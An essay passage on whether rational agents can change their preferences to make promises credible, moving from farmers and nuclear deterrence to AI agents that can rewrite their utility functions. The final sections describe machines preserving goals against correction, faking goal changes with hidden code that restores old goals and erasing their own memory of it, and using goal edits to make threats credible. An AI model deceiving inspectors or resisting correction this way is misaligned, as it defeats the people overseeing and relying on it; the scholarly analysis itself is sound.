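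Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, offers a rival account of how reasoning can change our ends. It argues that learning what the objects of our desires are like can show that they are incompatible, so that we have to revise our desires. On this view, the early farmer might come to want a day in his neighbour's field by discovering something good about it, but he learns nothing about what the day would be like from her offer of help. MacIntosh's 2013 paper defers a reply to Millgram's later work.

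### Is the change a kind of bad faith?

MacIntosh argues that a leader who hates killing can make herself want to kill without deceiving herself, because she has no false beliefs. She knows throughout that retaliation would kill millions, and only her attitude to it changes. Changing a belief because it was useful would break the rule that beliefs should follow the evidence, but MacIntosh finds no similar rule for what we want for its own sake.

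Kavka described such changes as corruption, and MacIntosh agrees about some of them. A leader would become irrational if she acquired a tendency to act against her preferences, or a desire to retaliate that clashed with everything else she wanted. David Lewis (1984) argues in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that acting on an implanted desire that doesn't fit a person's other desires is rational only in a minimal sense, because it doesn't serve her desires as a whole. MacIntosh therefore has the leader change her whole preference ranking, so that no remaining desire opposes retaliation once a deterrable enemy has attacked. Her new preferences are then objectionable only by the standard of her old ones, which favoured the change.

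This shows that the leader's new preferences are consistent. It doesn't fully answer the charge of bad faith, because her original objection to killing may not have been just another preference. If she opposed killing because of what it does to its victims, that reason is as good after the attack as it was before. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes the view that no rational agent can have senseless, destructive revenge as an end, since rationality may require more than serving whatever ends one has. If this is right, it counts against the leader's new preferences but not the farmer's, because repaying a day's help isn't a senseless thing to want, even for a man who would once have preferred not to.

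### Can people change like this?

MacIntosh thinks that growing up involves changes of this sort. A teenager who wants his friends' acceptance may get it only when he stops depending on their approval. MacIntosh also writes that children begin with the aims of "tiny, selfish gorillas". Adults can easily see through them, so children must come to care about fairness for its own sake to get the trust and approval they originally wanted.

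These are the most convincing examples in his papers, but they describe slow changes. A child learns to care about fairness through years of reward, habit and imitation, not by noticing that caring would be advantageous. Hume's account of how parents teach children to disapprove of broken promises describes a similar process. A farmer raised this way would already care about keeping his word before he made his bargain, so he would not need to revise his preferences.

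MacIntosh argues that it can be possible to change even other preferences that seem too closely tied to our bodies. The toxin will make you ill whatever you want, but he distinguishes finding something unpleasant from preferring to avoid it, and cites martyrs and religious people who whip themselves. You only have to come to prefer the nausea together with the intention and reward that came before it, and you can go on avoiding all other nausea. He concedes that some people may be unable to make this change. They have an excuse, but they would be foolish to agree to buy a house with a million dollars that they can't win.

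He also considers whether changing one preference would mean changing too many others. If you learn that it is going to rain, you also come to believe that you will need your umbrella and that the washing will get wet, and these further changes don't make it harder to believe that it will rain. He expects connected preferences to change together just as easily. This seems optimistic, since most of us find it harder to change how we feel about people we dislike than to change a belief about the weather.

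Another difficulty is that the new preference is so narrow. If we ask the farmer why he wants to spend this day in this field, when he still dislikes field work and doesn't care about his neighbour, he can only answer that he committed himself to it to get her help. That sounds more like a belief that he ought to keep such commitments than a taste he has acquired. MacIntosh can call it a preference, because it ranks the farmer's options and moves him to act. But someone who thinks that promises give us reasons without changing what we want would describe the farmer in almost the same words.

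### Is it immoral?

MacIntosh responds to the objection that a theory must be wrong if it makes mass killing rational. He first replies that his subject is what serves an agent's ends, whether or not those ends are moral. He adds that a leader who starts with good values and reasons correctly from them arguably remains moral, even when they lead her to adopt terrible ones. He also thinks it unfair to call her a monster for changing her aims, because she would also have been one if she had kept them and let half the planet die without trying to prevent it.

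Lewis shows how we can avoid this dilemma. He thinks that the leader was right to form the intention and would be wrong to carry it out. These judgements are consistent because they are about different acts on different days. He would describe her as a strange mixture of good and evil, and he sees no need for a single verdict on her. (He also thinks that real nuclear deterrence doesn't fit Kavka's description, and that the paradox has only done harm in public debate.)

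In *Categorically Rational Preferences and the Structure of Morality*, MacIntosh argues that immoral preferences would never arise if everyone started with rationally permissible ones and chose rationally from then on. His argument doesn't help a leader whose rival is already planning an attack. It also depends on a further theory about which initial preferences are permissible, and the five steps contain no such restriction. Suppose a gang offers to bring in the early farmer's corn if he will burn down a stranger's barn afterwards, and its members are good at reading people. If he doesn't care about the stranger, the five steps imply that he should start wanting to burn the barn. The new preference makes him a trustworthy partner for anyone who can do him a favor first, including people whom nobody should help.

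### Does forbidding the change lead to a contradiction?

MacIntosh has one argument that he thinks defeats all these objections together. Each of them, in his view, assumes that there is some aim that a rational person must always keep. He tries to show that this assumption contradicts itself. Applied to the leader, the argument runs:

1. A rational agent must always act to advance its aim, which in her case is to minimise harm.
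2. It must never intend, even conditionally, to act against that aim.
3. A hypnotist could make her intend to retaliate if attacked, and this would make an attack much less likely.
4. By the rule in step 1, she should visit the hypnotist. By the rule in step 2, she should not, because she would come away with a forbidden intention.
5. No true theory can both require and forbid the same visit, so there is no aim that a rational agent must always keep.

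Step 4 is the weak point, because a rule about which intentions are rational doesn't forbid doing things that will cause you to have irrational ones. Parfit's man with the robber in his house rationally takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and what he does under its influence is irrational. We can hold both opinions without giving him contradictory advice about whether to take the drug. Similarly, we can tell the leader to visit the hypnotist and add that the intention she acquires there will be irrational.

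MacIntosh's own view of belief allows this combination. He thinks that a belief held for money is irrational, but that a hypnotist who could implant it might be worth visiting if the prize were large enough. Nobody concludes from this that the rules of evidence contradict themselves. MacIntosh could answer that evidence and action are separate subjects, whereas both of the leader's rules concern action. But two rules about action can still apply to different things, and here one applies to a visit and the other to an intention.

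If we read the rule in step 2 more strictly, as forbidding her to do anything that would leave her with such an intention, the two rules do conflict. But her critics can give up the strict rule and keep the fixed aim. MacIntosh thinks this is impossible because nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. The hypnotist's patient, however, only has to intend the act, whether or not she does so rationally.

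He also considers an aim with the prohibition built in, such as minimising harm but never by means of an intention to cause harm. He imagines a demon who will make you violate this aim at once unless you do something that leaves you with a conditional intention to violate it later. He says you have a duty to comply with your aim as often as possible, so the conflict returns. But people who accept absolute prohibitions usually treat them as limits on what they may do now, rather than as aims to comply with as often as possible. Someone who believes that she must never torture anyone needn't agree to torture one person today to stop herself from torturing two tomorrow.

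So a person who thinks some of her ends are not open to revision can consistently refuse to revise them, even when refusing leaves her much worse off. The early farmer has no such ends. He wants his corn brought in with as little trouble as possible, and if he can find a way to start wanting to return his neighbour's help, everything he now cares about gives him reason to use it.

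## Should the change be judged by the old preferences or the new ones?

MacIntosh's farmer acquires a preference so narrow that it does him no harm after the harvest. A real change of heart might be broader. Suppose the early farmer can acquire the desire to return his neighbour's help only by acquiring a desire to help anyone who asks. He retires to Florida as planned, where n strangers each ask him for a day's work and give him nothing in return. Each day he works for them lowers his utility by 2, as measured by his old utility function.

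By his old utility function, the change is worth 3 − 2n, where n is the number of strangers who ask for help. He gains 1 if one stranger asks and loses 1 if two do. Once he has changed, though, he would rather help each stranger than refuse. Suppose his new function is the old one with a penalty of 3 for every refusal, so that helping a stranger is worth −2 and refusing is worth −3. By this new function, his life with the change is still worth 3 − 2n. Without the change, he would have had no deal and refused n strangers, which is worth −3n. The difference is 3 + n, so the more strangers ask, the better the change looks to him.

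| Strangers who ask | Value of the change by the old function | Value of the change by the new function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 |
| 5 | −7 | 8 |

### Room for only one utility function

Expected utility theory doesn't settle which column he should use. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes the value of an act a as

V(a) = Σ P(s‖a) × U(a & s).

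Here P(s‖a) is the probability of state s, supposing that the agent does a. The formula uses a utility function U, but doesn't specify which one to use when a person has different functions at different times. A farmer who expects two strangers maximises expected utility by rejecting the change if U is his old function, and by making it if U is his new one.

One might reply that the farmer has only one utility function when he decides, and that it already includes whatever concern he has for his later values. Pettigrew would accept this if utilities only represented preferences. But he thinks they are real attitudes that people consult when they deliberate, so he distinguishes the *local* utilities someone has at a given time from the *decision-making* utilities she should use for a choice. Even if Pettigrew is wrong about utilities, the reply doesn't help the farmer much. If the farmer is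 wondering how much his later preferences should matter to him, his present ranking isn't complete yet.

### New information and new wants

Many changes of preference don't raise this problem. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish *derived* preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from *fundamental* preferences, which don't. If you learn that the lottery ticket in someone's left hand is the winner, you will prefer it to the one in the right hand, but you wanted the winning ticket all along. Similarly, if the farmer heard that his neighbour would pay him well for his day's work, he would come to prefer going. His utility function would stay the same, and only his probabilities would change.

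Information can also cause a fundamental change in preferences. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, an outgoing person reads a letter about the death of someone he loves and loses his interest in company. The change is fundamental because he hasn't discovered that parties are a poor way of getting something else he wants. MacIntosh's farmer also changes in this way when he hears his neighbour's offer.

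### Judging by present preferences

The simplest answer is to act at each moment on one's current preferences. Its defenders argue that it makes no sense to choose means to ends that one has given up or not yet adopted. A farmer who follows this rule makes the change if he expects fewer than 1.5 strangers on average. He then helps his neighbour and everyone else who asks, even if five strangers turn up and he ends up 7 worse off, by his old function, than if he had never changed.

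On MacIntosh's answer, an agent uses his old preferences to choose new ones, then acts on the new ones. This also suits the farmer whose crop ripens later, who couldn't trust his neighbor's promise if the neighbor would still be acting on his old utility function in the second week.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, supports the rule for preferences that rest on ideals. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he had to give equal weight to all his present and future desires, he would have to think twice before signing a petition that might embarrass his respectable older self. Parfit objects that this treats ideals as mere tastes. Someone who finds his future values contemptible can't sensibly count them equally with the values he now accepts. (A machine that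 could rewrite its own goals might leave most of them alone for a similar reason.)

The rule works less well for tastes. Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat broccoli, and he hated it. The farmer's calculation may contain the same mistake. If each day in Florida counts as a loss of 2 for him only because he finds the work dull, and the change would make him enjoy it, he has nothing to lose. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then, and a wish to avoid dull work is often conditional in the same way.

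Other desires aren't conditional in this way. Suppose the farmer is earning money for an orphanage, as in Gauthier's variant. The orphans lose a day's wages for each day he gives to a stranger, and the prospect that he will stop caring about them doesn't satisfy his present concern. So 3 − 2n is right if his old aims are of this kind, or if he would still find the work just as dull. It overstates his loss if he would come to enjoy the work.

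### Judging by the preferences one will have when acting

The broccoli example suggests judging each part of a life by the preferences the person has while living it. Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to justify changing oneself. His example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity much more than she does now, and police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. Under this rule she has to join the police, however much her values would change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you would change your values whenever the new ones would be better satisfied.

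The rule has a further problem when utility only represents preferences. We gave the changed farmer a penalty of 3 for refusing a stranger. We could instead have given him a bonus of 3 for helping one, so that helping is worth 1 and refusing 0. The two versions describe the same preferences, as did the penalty and the bonus for eating breakfast. But if we judge the changed life by the new function and the unchanged life by the old one, the change is worth 3 − 2n with the penalty and 3 + n with the bonus. To choose between these figures, we would need to know about his welfare, particularly whether he would enjoy helping strangers or just feel terrible if he refused.

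### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and possible future selves like members of a group and basing her decisions on a weighted average of their utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with Anne, who used to want a family, now prefers to travel, and would probably prefer family life if she had a child. Her past and future selves value settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self values settling down at 1 and travelling at 2. If the past self gets a weight of 0.1, the present self 0.6 and the future self 0.3, settling down scores 1.4 and travelling 1.6. On this proposal she should travel, though two of the three selves would rather settle down.

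If the farmer gives his new function a weight of w and his old one the rest, the change is worth

(1 − w)(3 − 2n) + w(3 + n) = 3 − 2n + 3wn.

With two strangers, the bargain is worthwhile if w, his concern for his later self, is more than 1/6. With ten strangers, w has to be more than about 0.57.

These figures assume that both functions use the same scale. Multiplying the new function by ten would leave the preferences it describes unchanged, but it would count for ten times as much in the average. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to how to compare utilities between selves. The weights are also largely up to the chooser. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves that share more of the chooser's present memories, beliefs and values, and some weight to a past self whose sacrifices now benefit the chooser. Strohmaier and Messerli find this approach more promising than relying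 on present preferences alone, but they hesitate to bring broadly moral considerations into a theory of instrumental choice.

For promises, averaging the old and new utility functions is more helpful when the farmer decides whether to change than when he has to keep his promise. In the second week, staying at home is better by 2 under his old function, and helping is better by 1 under his new one. If he gives the old function a weight of more than 1/3, he stays at home, and he would need a larger penalty before his neighbour could trust him.

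### One decision tree, two sensible answers

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn doubts that we can find the right rule by looking only at someone's successive preferences. Economists usually model foreseen changes as a tree that lists the options, probabilities and utilities the person will have at each choice point. Spohn thinks that resolute choice, which McClennen recommends, and sophisticated choice are each sometimes reasonable, but that the tree doesn't contain the information we need to tell when.

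He supports this with two stories that fit the same decision tree. In both, you prefer one option to another, with utilities of 1 and 0. You can either protect this preference and act on it, or accept an even chance that it will be reversed. In the first story, a beautiful brochure has made you want a €3,000 holiday, but it is too late in the evening to book. You can resolve to book in the morning or sleep on it. In the second, you are about to walk past street hawkers selling trinkets you don't want. You can ignore them or let them try to change your mind.

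By your present preferences, protecting the preference is worth 1 and exposing it is worth ½ in both stories. Yet it seems reasonable to sleep on the holiday decision and to ignore the hawkers. Spohn suggests that the difference depends on whether you consider your later standpoint better or worse than your present one. People often judge better after a night's sleep and worse under pressure from a salesman. He admits he doesn't know how to build this into a general decision rule.

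One could answer that someone who distrusts her own excitement already prefers to wait, so a fuller description of her present preferences would give the right result. Spohn expects such replies and thinks one could always construct new examples to meet them. But his suggestion helps with the farmer's case even if we should start from present preferences. A pill that made the farmer want to help people would neither teach him anything nor cloud his judgement, so he has no reason to defer to the man he would become. A child who learns to care about fairness may be different, because she may also come to understand other people better.

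### The young Russian and his wife

The farmer wants to acquire new preferences, but people also make commitments because they are afraid of acquiring them. Parfit's example, which he first used in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

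She should refuse if we judge by the preferences he had when he signed, and agree if we judge by the ones he has now. Averaging the two may not settle the matter, because the young man and the older man can each give little weight to a self whose values are so far from his own. If we follow Spohn's suggestion, we have to ask whether he has become corrupted or learned something over the years. The young man is sure that he will be corrupted, but Parfit admits that there may be something arrogant about assuming that one is more likely to be right now than later.

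The wife made the promise and the Russian received it, so we would normally expect him to be able to release her. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The husband is unlike a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked you to withhold, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, while the husband is of sound mind. Parfit concludes that the wife can think her promise still binds her only if she thinks that she made it to someone else. She may feel that the young man she married no longer exists and so can't release her, just as nobody could release her from a promise to a man who has since died to help his children.

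The Russian had good reason to involve his wife, since he could have released himself from a promise made only to himself. Pettigrew's Fernando uses a commitment device instead of a second person. His pension scheme lets him commit a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows he will later prefer to leave the money to his children. Nobody can reverse the decision, even if he later has good reasons for wanting to.

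Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that dividing people into successive selves causes more trouble than this story suggests. Parfit finds it plausible that I can't bind my later selves by a promise, just as I can't bind other people. But then, Beck objects, the young Russian isn't entitled to sign away land that a later self will inherit. And if the wife has also become a new self over the twenty or so years, she never made the promise. Her marriage vows may have lapsed when her husband's earlier self died, which would make her his widow, with no power to revoke anything.

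Parfit could reply that people often dispose of things their older selves would have liked to keep, such as savings. But this answers the objection only in part, because the Russian signs before the land is his. Beck makes the stronger point that the husband has kept many of his memories and character traits. If selves differ by degrees, he should also have kept some of his power to release his wife. Her loyalty to the young man is understandable, but it doesn't show that the older man has no say.

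The idea of successive selves would be an even bigger problem for the claim that promising changes the promiser. If new values made a new self, and a new self didn't inherit old promises, then a farmer whose promise changed him deeply enough would no longer be bound by it. MacIntosh's farmer avoids this problem because he changes very little, and does so before he gives his word.

But suppose the farmer's new preference wears off the night before he is due in his neighbour's field. He would again rather stay at home, but he can't release himself from the promise, because he made it to her and she still wants him to come. The Russian had to ask his wife to ignore any release he might later give, because he had the power to give one. The farmer's neighbour keeps her claim on him without such an arrangement, but the claim alone won't get him to her field if he no longer cares about keeping his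 word.

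## Would a machine that can rewrite its goals do so to make its promises credible?

The early farmer can't decide to want a day in his neighbour's field, and she has to judge from his face and voice whether he wants it. A computer program might have neither problem. If its utility function were part of its code, it could edit that code to add a penalty for breach, then show the result to anyone it wanted to bargain with. Most of the theory concerns idealised agents of this kind, and much of it starts from an argument that they would not change their goals.

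### Why a machine would protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that considers adopting the goal of burning books, perhaps at the suggestion of an arsonist. After the change, it would burn them willingly. But it has to decide while it still loves books, and by its present utility function the change would be a disaster. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their utility functions.

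He allows three exceptions. Two seem unlikely to him: an agent might have a utility function that refers to its own stored utility function, or might need to save the memory the function takes up. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, arises when an opponent can learn what the agent values. The agent might add to its utility function a preference for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and then reveal it to deter the opponent from attacking.

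That is a threat, but a promise could work the same way. A program in the early farmer's position could add a penalty for breaking its word to its utility function, and the late farmer would help if she could see the penalty. The program would still judge the change by its present function, as in the argument for protecting goals, but it would reach a different conclusion because the late farmer would respond to the change.

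The argument also supports keeping the promise after the program has changed its utility function. Under the new function, the program prefers helping to breaking its word, so it has the same reason to protect this function as it had to protect the old one. This is MacIntosh's answer to the reversion problem, applied to software.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't protect goals in this way, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. It hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal when it drops it, and any later failure doesn't concern a goal it still has. If they are right, the late farmer couldn't count on the program's rationality to stop it from deleting its penalty as soon as she had finished her work.

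In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic used a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

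The critic seems right if Marian wants the wall to be blue. If she only wanted never to fail at whatever goals she had at the time, she could let this one lapse without any loss. The late farmer should therefore hope that the program wants its promise kept, not just to avoid breaking promises it still cares about.

### What the agent has to foresee

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent's action consists of something it does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will use at the next step. The environment then returns an observation. Every step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

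Whether the agent changes its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it assumes will be choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present or its changed self | It adopts a function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self | It is indifferent to changing itself, and may do so by accident |
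| Realistic | Its present one | Its changed self | It makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. A hedonistic program sets its utility to 1 whatever happens, so it no longer needs to win games. An ignorant program would expect to keep playing as before, so it would have no reason to avoid the change. A realistic program predicts that its altered self would play badly, and it rates that outcome as worse because it still evaluates the future by chess results.

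Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will choose equally well by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The agent might still rewrite itself to run faster, but it won't adopt goals that make it act worse by its original ones.

The proof assumes that what the agent observes depends on what it does in the world, not on how it has modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and it is reasonable if nobody else can see inside the agent. But the kind of promise Omohundro's exception suggests works only if someone else can see inside the agent.

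In the harvest example, the early farmer should adopt a breach penalty only if 3r is greater than 5s, where r and s are the probabilities that the late farmer helps him with and without it. The same condition applies to a program that can add a penalty in the first week. Under the assumption, r and s are equal, so the program should never add one. If the late farmer can see the penalty, r may be high enough to make it worth adding. A realistic agent may therefore change its goals, but only when somebody can see them.

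### Three conditions and a game with Alice

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop Omohundro's exception in detail. They consider an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine whose abilities aren't confined to particular tasks. They think three conditions account for most cases in which it would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
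2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Expecting to do better is probably enough by itself, but they think a machine will usually expect this only if the other two conditions hold. A machine that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need anyone's trust, so it would probably keep its original goals.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing a utility function can be the better choice even by the old function, because some benefits may depend on the change itself. If a benefit depended only on behaviour, the machine could apparently behave that way and keep its function. They imagine a villain with a scanner who will shoot you unless your utility function becomes the one he demands. The late farmer is a much gentler example. She responds to what the early farmer will want next week, so good behaviour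 this week is no substitute for a change in what the early farmer will want.

Their game with Alice has the same structure as the harvest. Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the machine promises her a reward for playing Nice. She foresees that the machine won't pay, so she plays Mean. If the machine visibly gives itself a large disutility for breaking its word, she plays Nice, and the machine is better off by its old utility function even after paying the reward.

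The machine shouldn't make itself honest in every respect, though. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, and if they can't tell which it is, they raid the surrounding fields. If they know the machine can lie, they ignore its claims and always raid. If they know it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so they can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. If a raid lowers the machine's utility by 1 and losing the castle lowers it by 10, the expected loss is 5 when it can't lie and 1 when it can. It would do better to penalise broken promises than lies in general.

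### A reputation that is easy to replace

A machine that expects many future dealings might be trustworthy without changing its goals, because it has a reputation to protect. But Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to change its goals makes this reputation less valuable, since a machine that publicly cheated one partner could then rewrite itself so that new partners would believe its promises.

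The earlier example of a farmer who stays in the district shows the effect. He had a one-in-four chance of being found out, so he expected breaking his promise to gain him 2 and lose him 2.5 in future trust. If, once found out, he could win back everyone's trust by changing himself at a loss of 4, his expected loss would fall to 1, and he would break the promise.

This works only if the machine's new partners can check that it has really changed. But if they can check, Alice could have asked for the same change before she played Nice, instead of relying on the machine's reputation. Miller and colleagues think that people in her position would take a failure to change as a sign of dishonesty. They compare the change to a spell that everyone recognises and that forces whoever casts it to tell the truth. If such a spell existed, people would distrust anyone who went to a business negotiation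 without casting it. So if others know that a machine can rewrite itself, it may have to do so just to be trusted as much as it would have been without this ability.

### Would competition make machines alike?

Miller and colleagues also argue that competition could push machines with very different goals towards nearly the same utility function. They imagine many machines with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive. Falling slightly behind is fatal, and the machines don't agree to limit the competition. Each machine puts a fraction p of the weight in its utility function on influencing other agents, for example by caring about not betraying its allies, and leaves the rest on its original goal, such as making paperclips. If a higher p always brings in more resources, machines that keep too much weight on their original goal die out, and p approaches 1 among the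 survivors.

The answer depends largely on whether a higher p always helps. Miller and colleagues suggest that you would prefer an ally who gives loyalty to friends 51% of the weight to one who gives it 50%. In the harvest example, however, any breach penalty above 2 gets the early farmer his neighbour's help, and a larger penalty gains him nothing more. Competition under those conditions would make every machine just trustworthy enough to win cooperation and leave its other goals unchanged. Their argument is more convincing if the temptations to cheat vary widely, because a larger penalty then makes a machine reliable in more situations.

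Machines that can rewrite their goals will not necessarily converge on the same ones. If a machine benefits from being aggressive among passive machines, but two aggressive machines ruin each other, some of each type will survive. The machines might also protect their original goals by limiting which later changes they will accept.

Another of their examples shows why they would want such a limit. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each comes to value both products equally. Then they meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By the function they now share, the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now aims to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each of the two changes it accepted was an improvement by the function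 it had at the time.

The machine could have prevented this by refusing in advance any later change to its goals that would be worse by its *original* utility function, but its ally will want to inspect this safeguard closely. The safeguard must only block changes, because a thumbtack maximiser won't trust a partner whose original goal of making paperclips makes it easy to erase the new goal of making thumbtacks.

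### How could anyone check the change?

A machine would do even better by its old utility function if it could persuade others that it had changed without actually changing. Others know this, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine could show them its code. If it wanted to keep the details private, it could submit the code to a program that reports only its utility function. It might even rewrite itself to make its goals easier to read. Its behaviour would also reveal some of its values, since acting against them would lower its utility.

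None of this would be conclusive. The machine could hide a virus that will later restore its old utility function, then sincerely adopt a new one. Anyone who looked only at its present goals would find nothing wrong, and it might have altered its own memory so that it didn't know about the virus. It would have its own reason to search for the virus, because under its new utility function it wouldn't want to revert. But searching uses resources, and the other party has to be confident that the search was thorough.

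Omohundro also warns that if designers make a machine feel revulsion at rewriting itself, but its goals still favour the result, it may build another program to do what it is averse to doing itself. A breach penalty could have a similar loophole. A program penalised only for breaking its own word might help with the harvest and then have a second program take the corn back. An inspector would need to know what the penalty covered as well as how large it was.

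Inspection is even harder if no part of the code contains the utility function. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought few people expect AI to have a goal written explicitly in its code. The commenter thought the goal would more likely emerge from a complex system, as in present-day deep learning, but still found explicit utility functions useful for reasoning about AI.

Current standards for AI agents offer far less than a readable utility function. The Agent2Agent protocol requires each agent to provide a card with information such as its identity, provider, version and capabilities (Ao and Wu, 2026, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*), but the card doesn't certify any limits on the agent's behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a company may commit to fair dealing while its agent decides what that means during a negotiation.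 An agent may also build up trust and then defect when the stakes are highest, so a good record on small promises is weak evidence that it will keep a large one.

### Binding a machine without changing what it wants

The late farmer doesn't need a program with new goals if something else will make it help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes commitment devices such as escrow payments and legal contracts, which could connect AI agents to arrangements that people already use. If the program had to leave a deposit worth more than 2 with a third party and would lose it by failing to help, the late farmer would only have to check the deposit.

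In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) build enforcement into the environment. Each agent proposes an action, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry out the proposals, and if anyone declines, they all choose freely.

They test the idea on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. With the commitment stage added, neither player gains by departing from a plan in which both propose cooperation and commit to it. Committing is safe because the commitment takes effect only if the other player commits too. The agents' rewards stay the same, and they don't have to reveal their source code. But in the basic version each proposal covers a single round of simultaneous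 moves, while the farmers need a plan that still binds one of them a week later, and something to enforce it.

Programs that can read each other may not need an enforcer. Ao and Wu describe 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which players submit programs that inspect one another before acting. A player might submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If the other player submits the same program, both cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting a different one. Others can trust such a program even if it has no goals, because they can predict what its procedure will output, as they can with a follower of functional decision theory.

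*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews problems with this approach. Agents that can simulate each other may cooperate if only distrust is stopping them, but simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. Outcomes can be unstable even when the programs are fully transparent.

Ao and Wu study restrictions built into an AI that acts on a person's behalf. Their "moral AI" cannot defect, while an unconstrained AI lets its user choose whether to defect. Some users are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but cooperate only if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. Users can't see each other's type, but they can see which AI the other has chosen.

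In their illustration, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without AI, they can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. When moral AI is available, some conditional cooperators adopt it once the group makes up more than a sixth of the population, and the others then cooperate with the adopters. The restriction largely substitutes for a visible utility function, since other players can tell what the AI will do without knowing what its user wants.

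Selfish people can see the restriction too, and they take 5 from a user of moral AI, who gets nothing. If the types that earn more become more common over time, conditional cooperators decline towards a sixth of the population, and in the end nobody uses moral AI. If the restriction fails 10% of the time, the decline goes further, to a limit of about 15.5% instead of 16.7% by their formula. If people can refuse to deal, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts moral AI and turns away anyone who hasn't, but in other outcomes the selfish still come out ahead.

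The early farmer wouldn't have this problem, because he acts second. He could use a program that is bound to help only if the late farmer has already helped him, and she couldn't exploit it. Users of moral AI are vulnerable because it cooperates with everyone.

A deposit or an enforceable contract, where available, seems a better choice than rewriting goals, because it is easier to inspect and doesn't risk turning the machine into something that would score badly under its old utility function. New goals would be most useful where nobody can enforce a bargain, but the parties would then have to verify each other's code without outside help.

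### The same ability makes threats credible

A machine that can give itself a penalty for breaking promises can also give itself one for failing to carry out threats. It could threaten to punish Alice if she plays Mean, and she would believe the threat. Miller and colleagues consider two agents who must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that would visibly suffer an enormous loss of utility if it got less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents have given themselves this penalty, they get nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such incompatible commitments could lead to a "commitment race".

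Allowing promises and forbidding threats isn't enough to avoid the danger, because a credible promise can make extortion more profitable. In an example from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a hacker's ransomware has locked someone's data, and the victim is more likely to pay if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring it. It is also hard to program a machine to refuse blackmail. As Miller and colleagues point out, the machine would need to distinguish a demand for $80 out of $100 from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

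Binding commitments are especially dangerous when they rest on a mistake, such as a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system. A person might hesitate and save everyone, but some threats are credible only if no person can intervene, so those who make them have a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The designers may not be able to correct the machine later. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to change a badly specified utility function, which would include one that made it retaliate.

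Promises have a safeguard that threats lack, because the late farmer can release the program from its promise. A threat would be useless if its target could cancel it, so someone else would need the power to call the program off. A target who knew this would have less reason to believe the threat.

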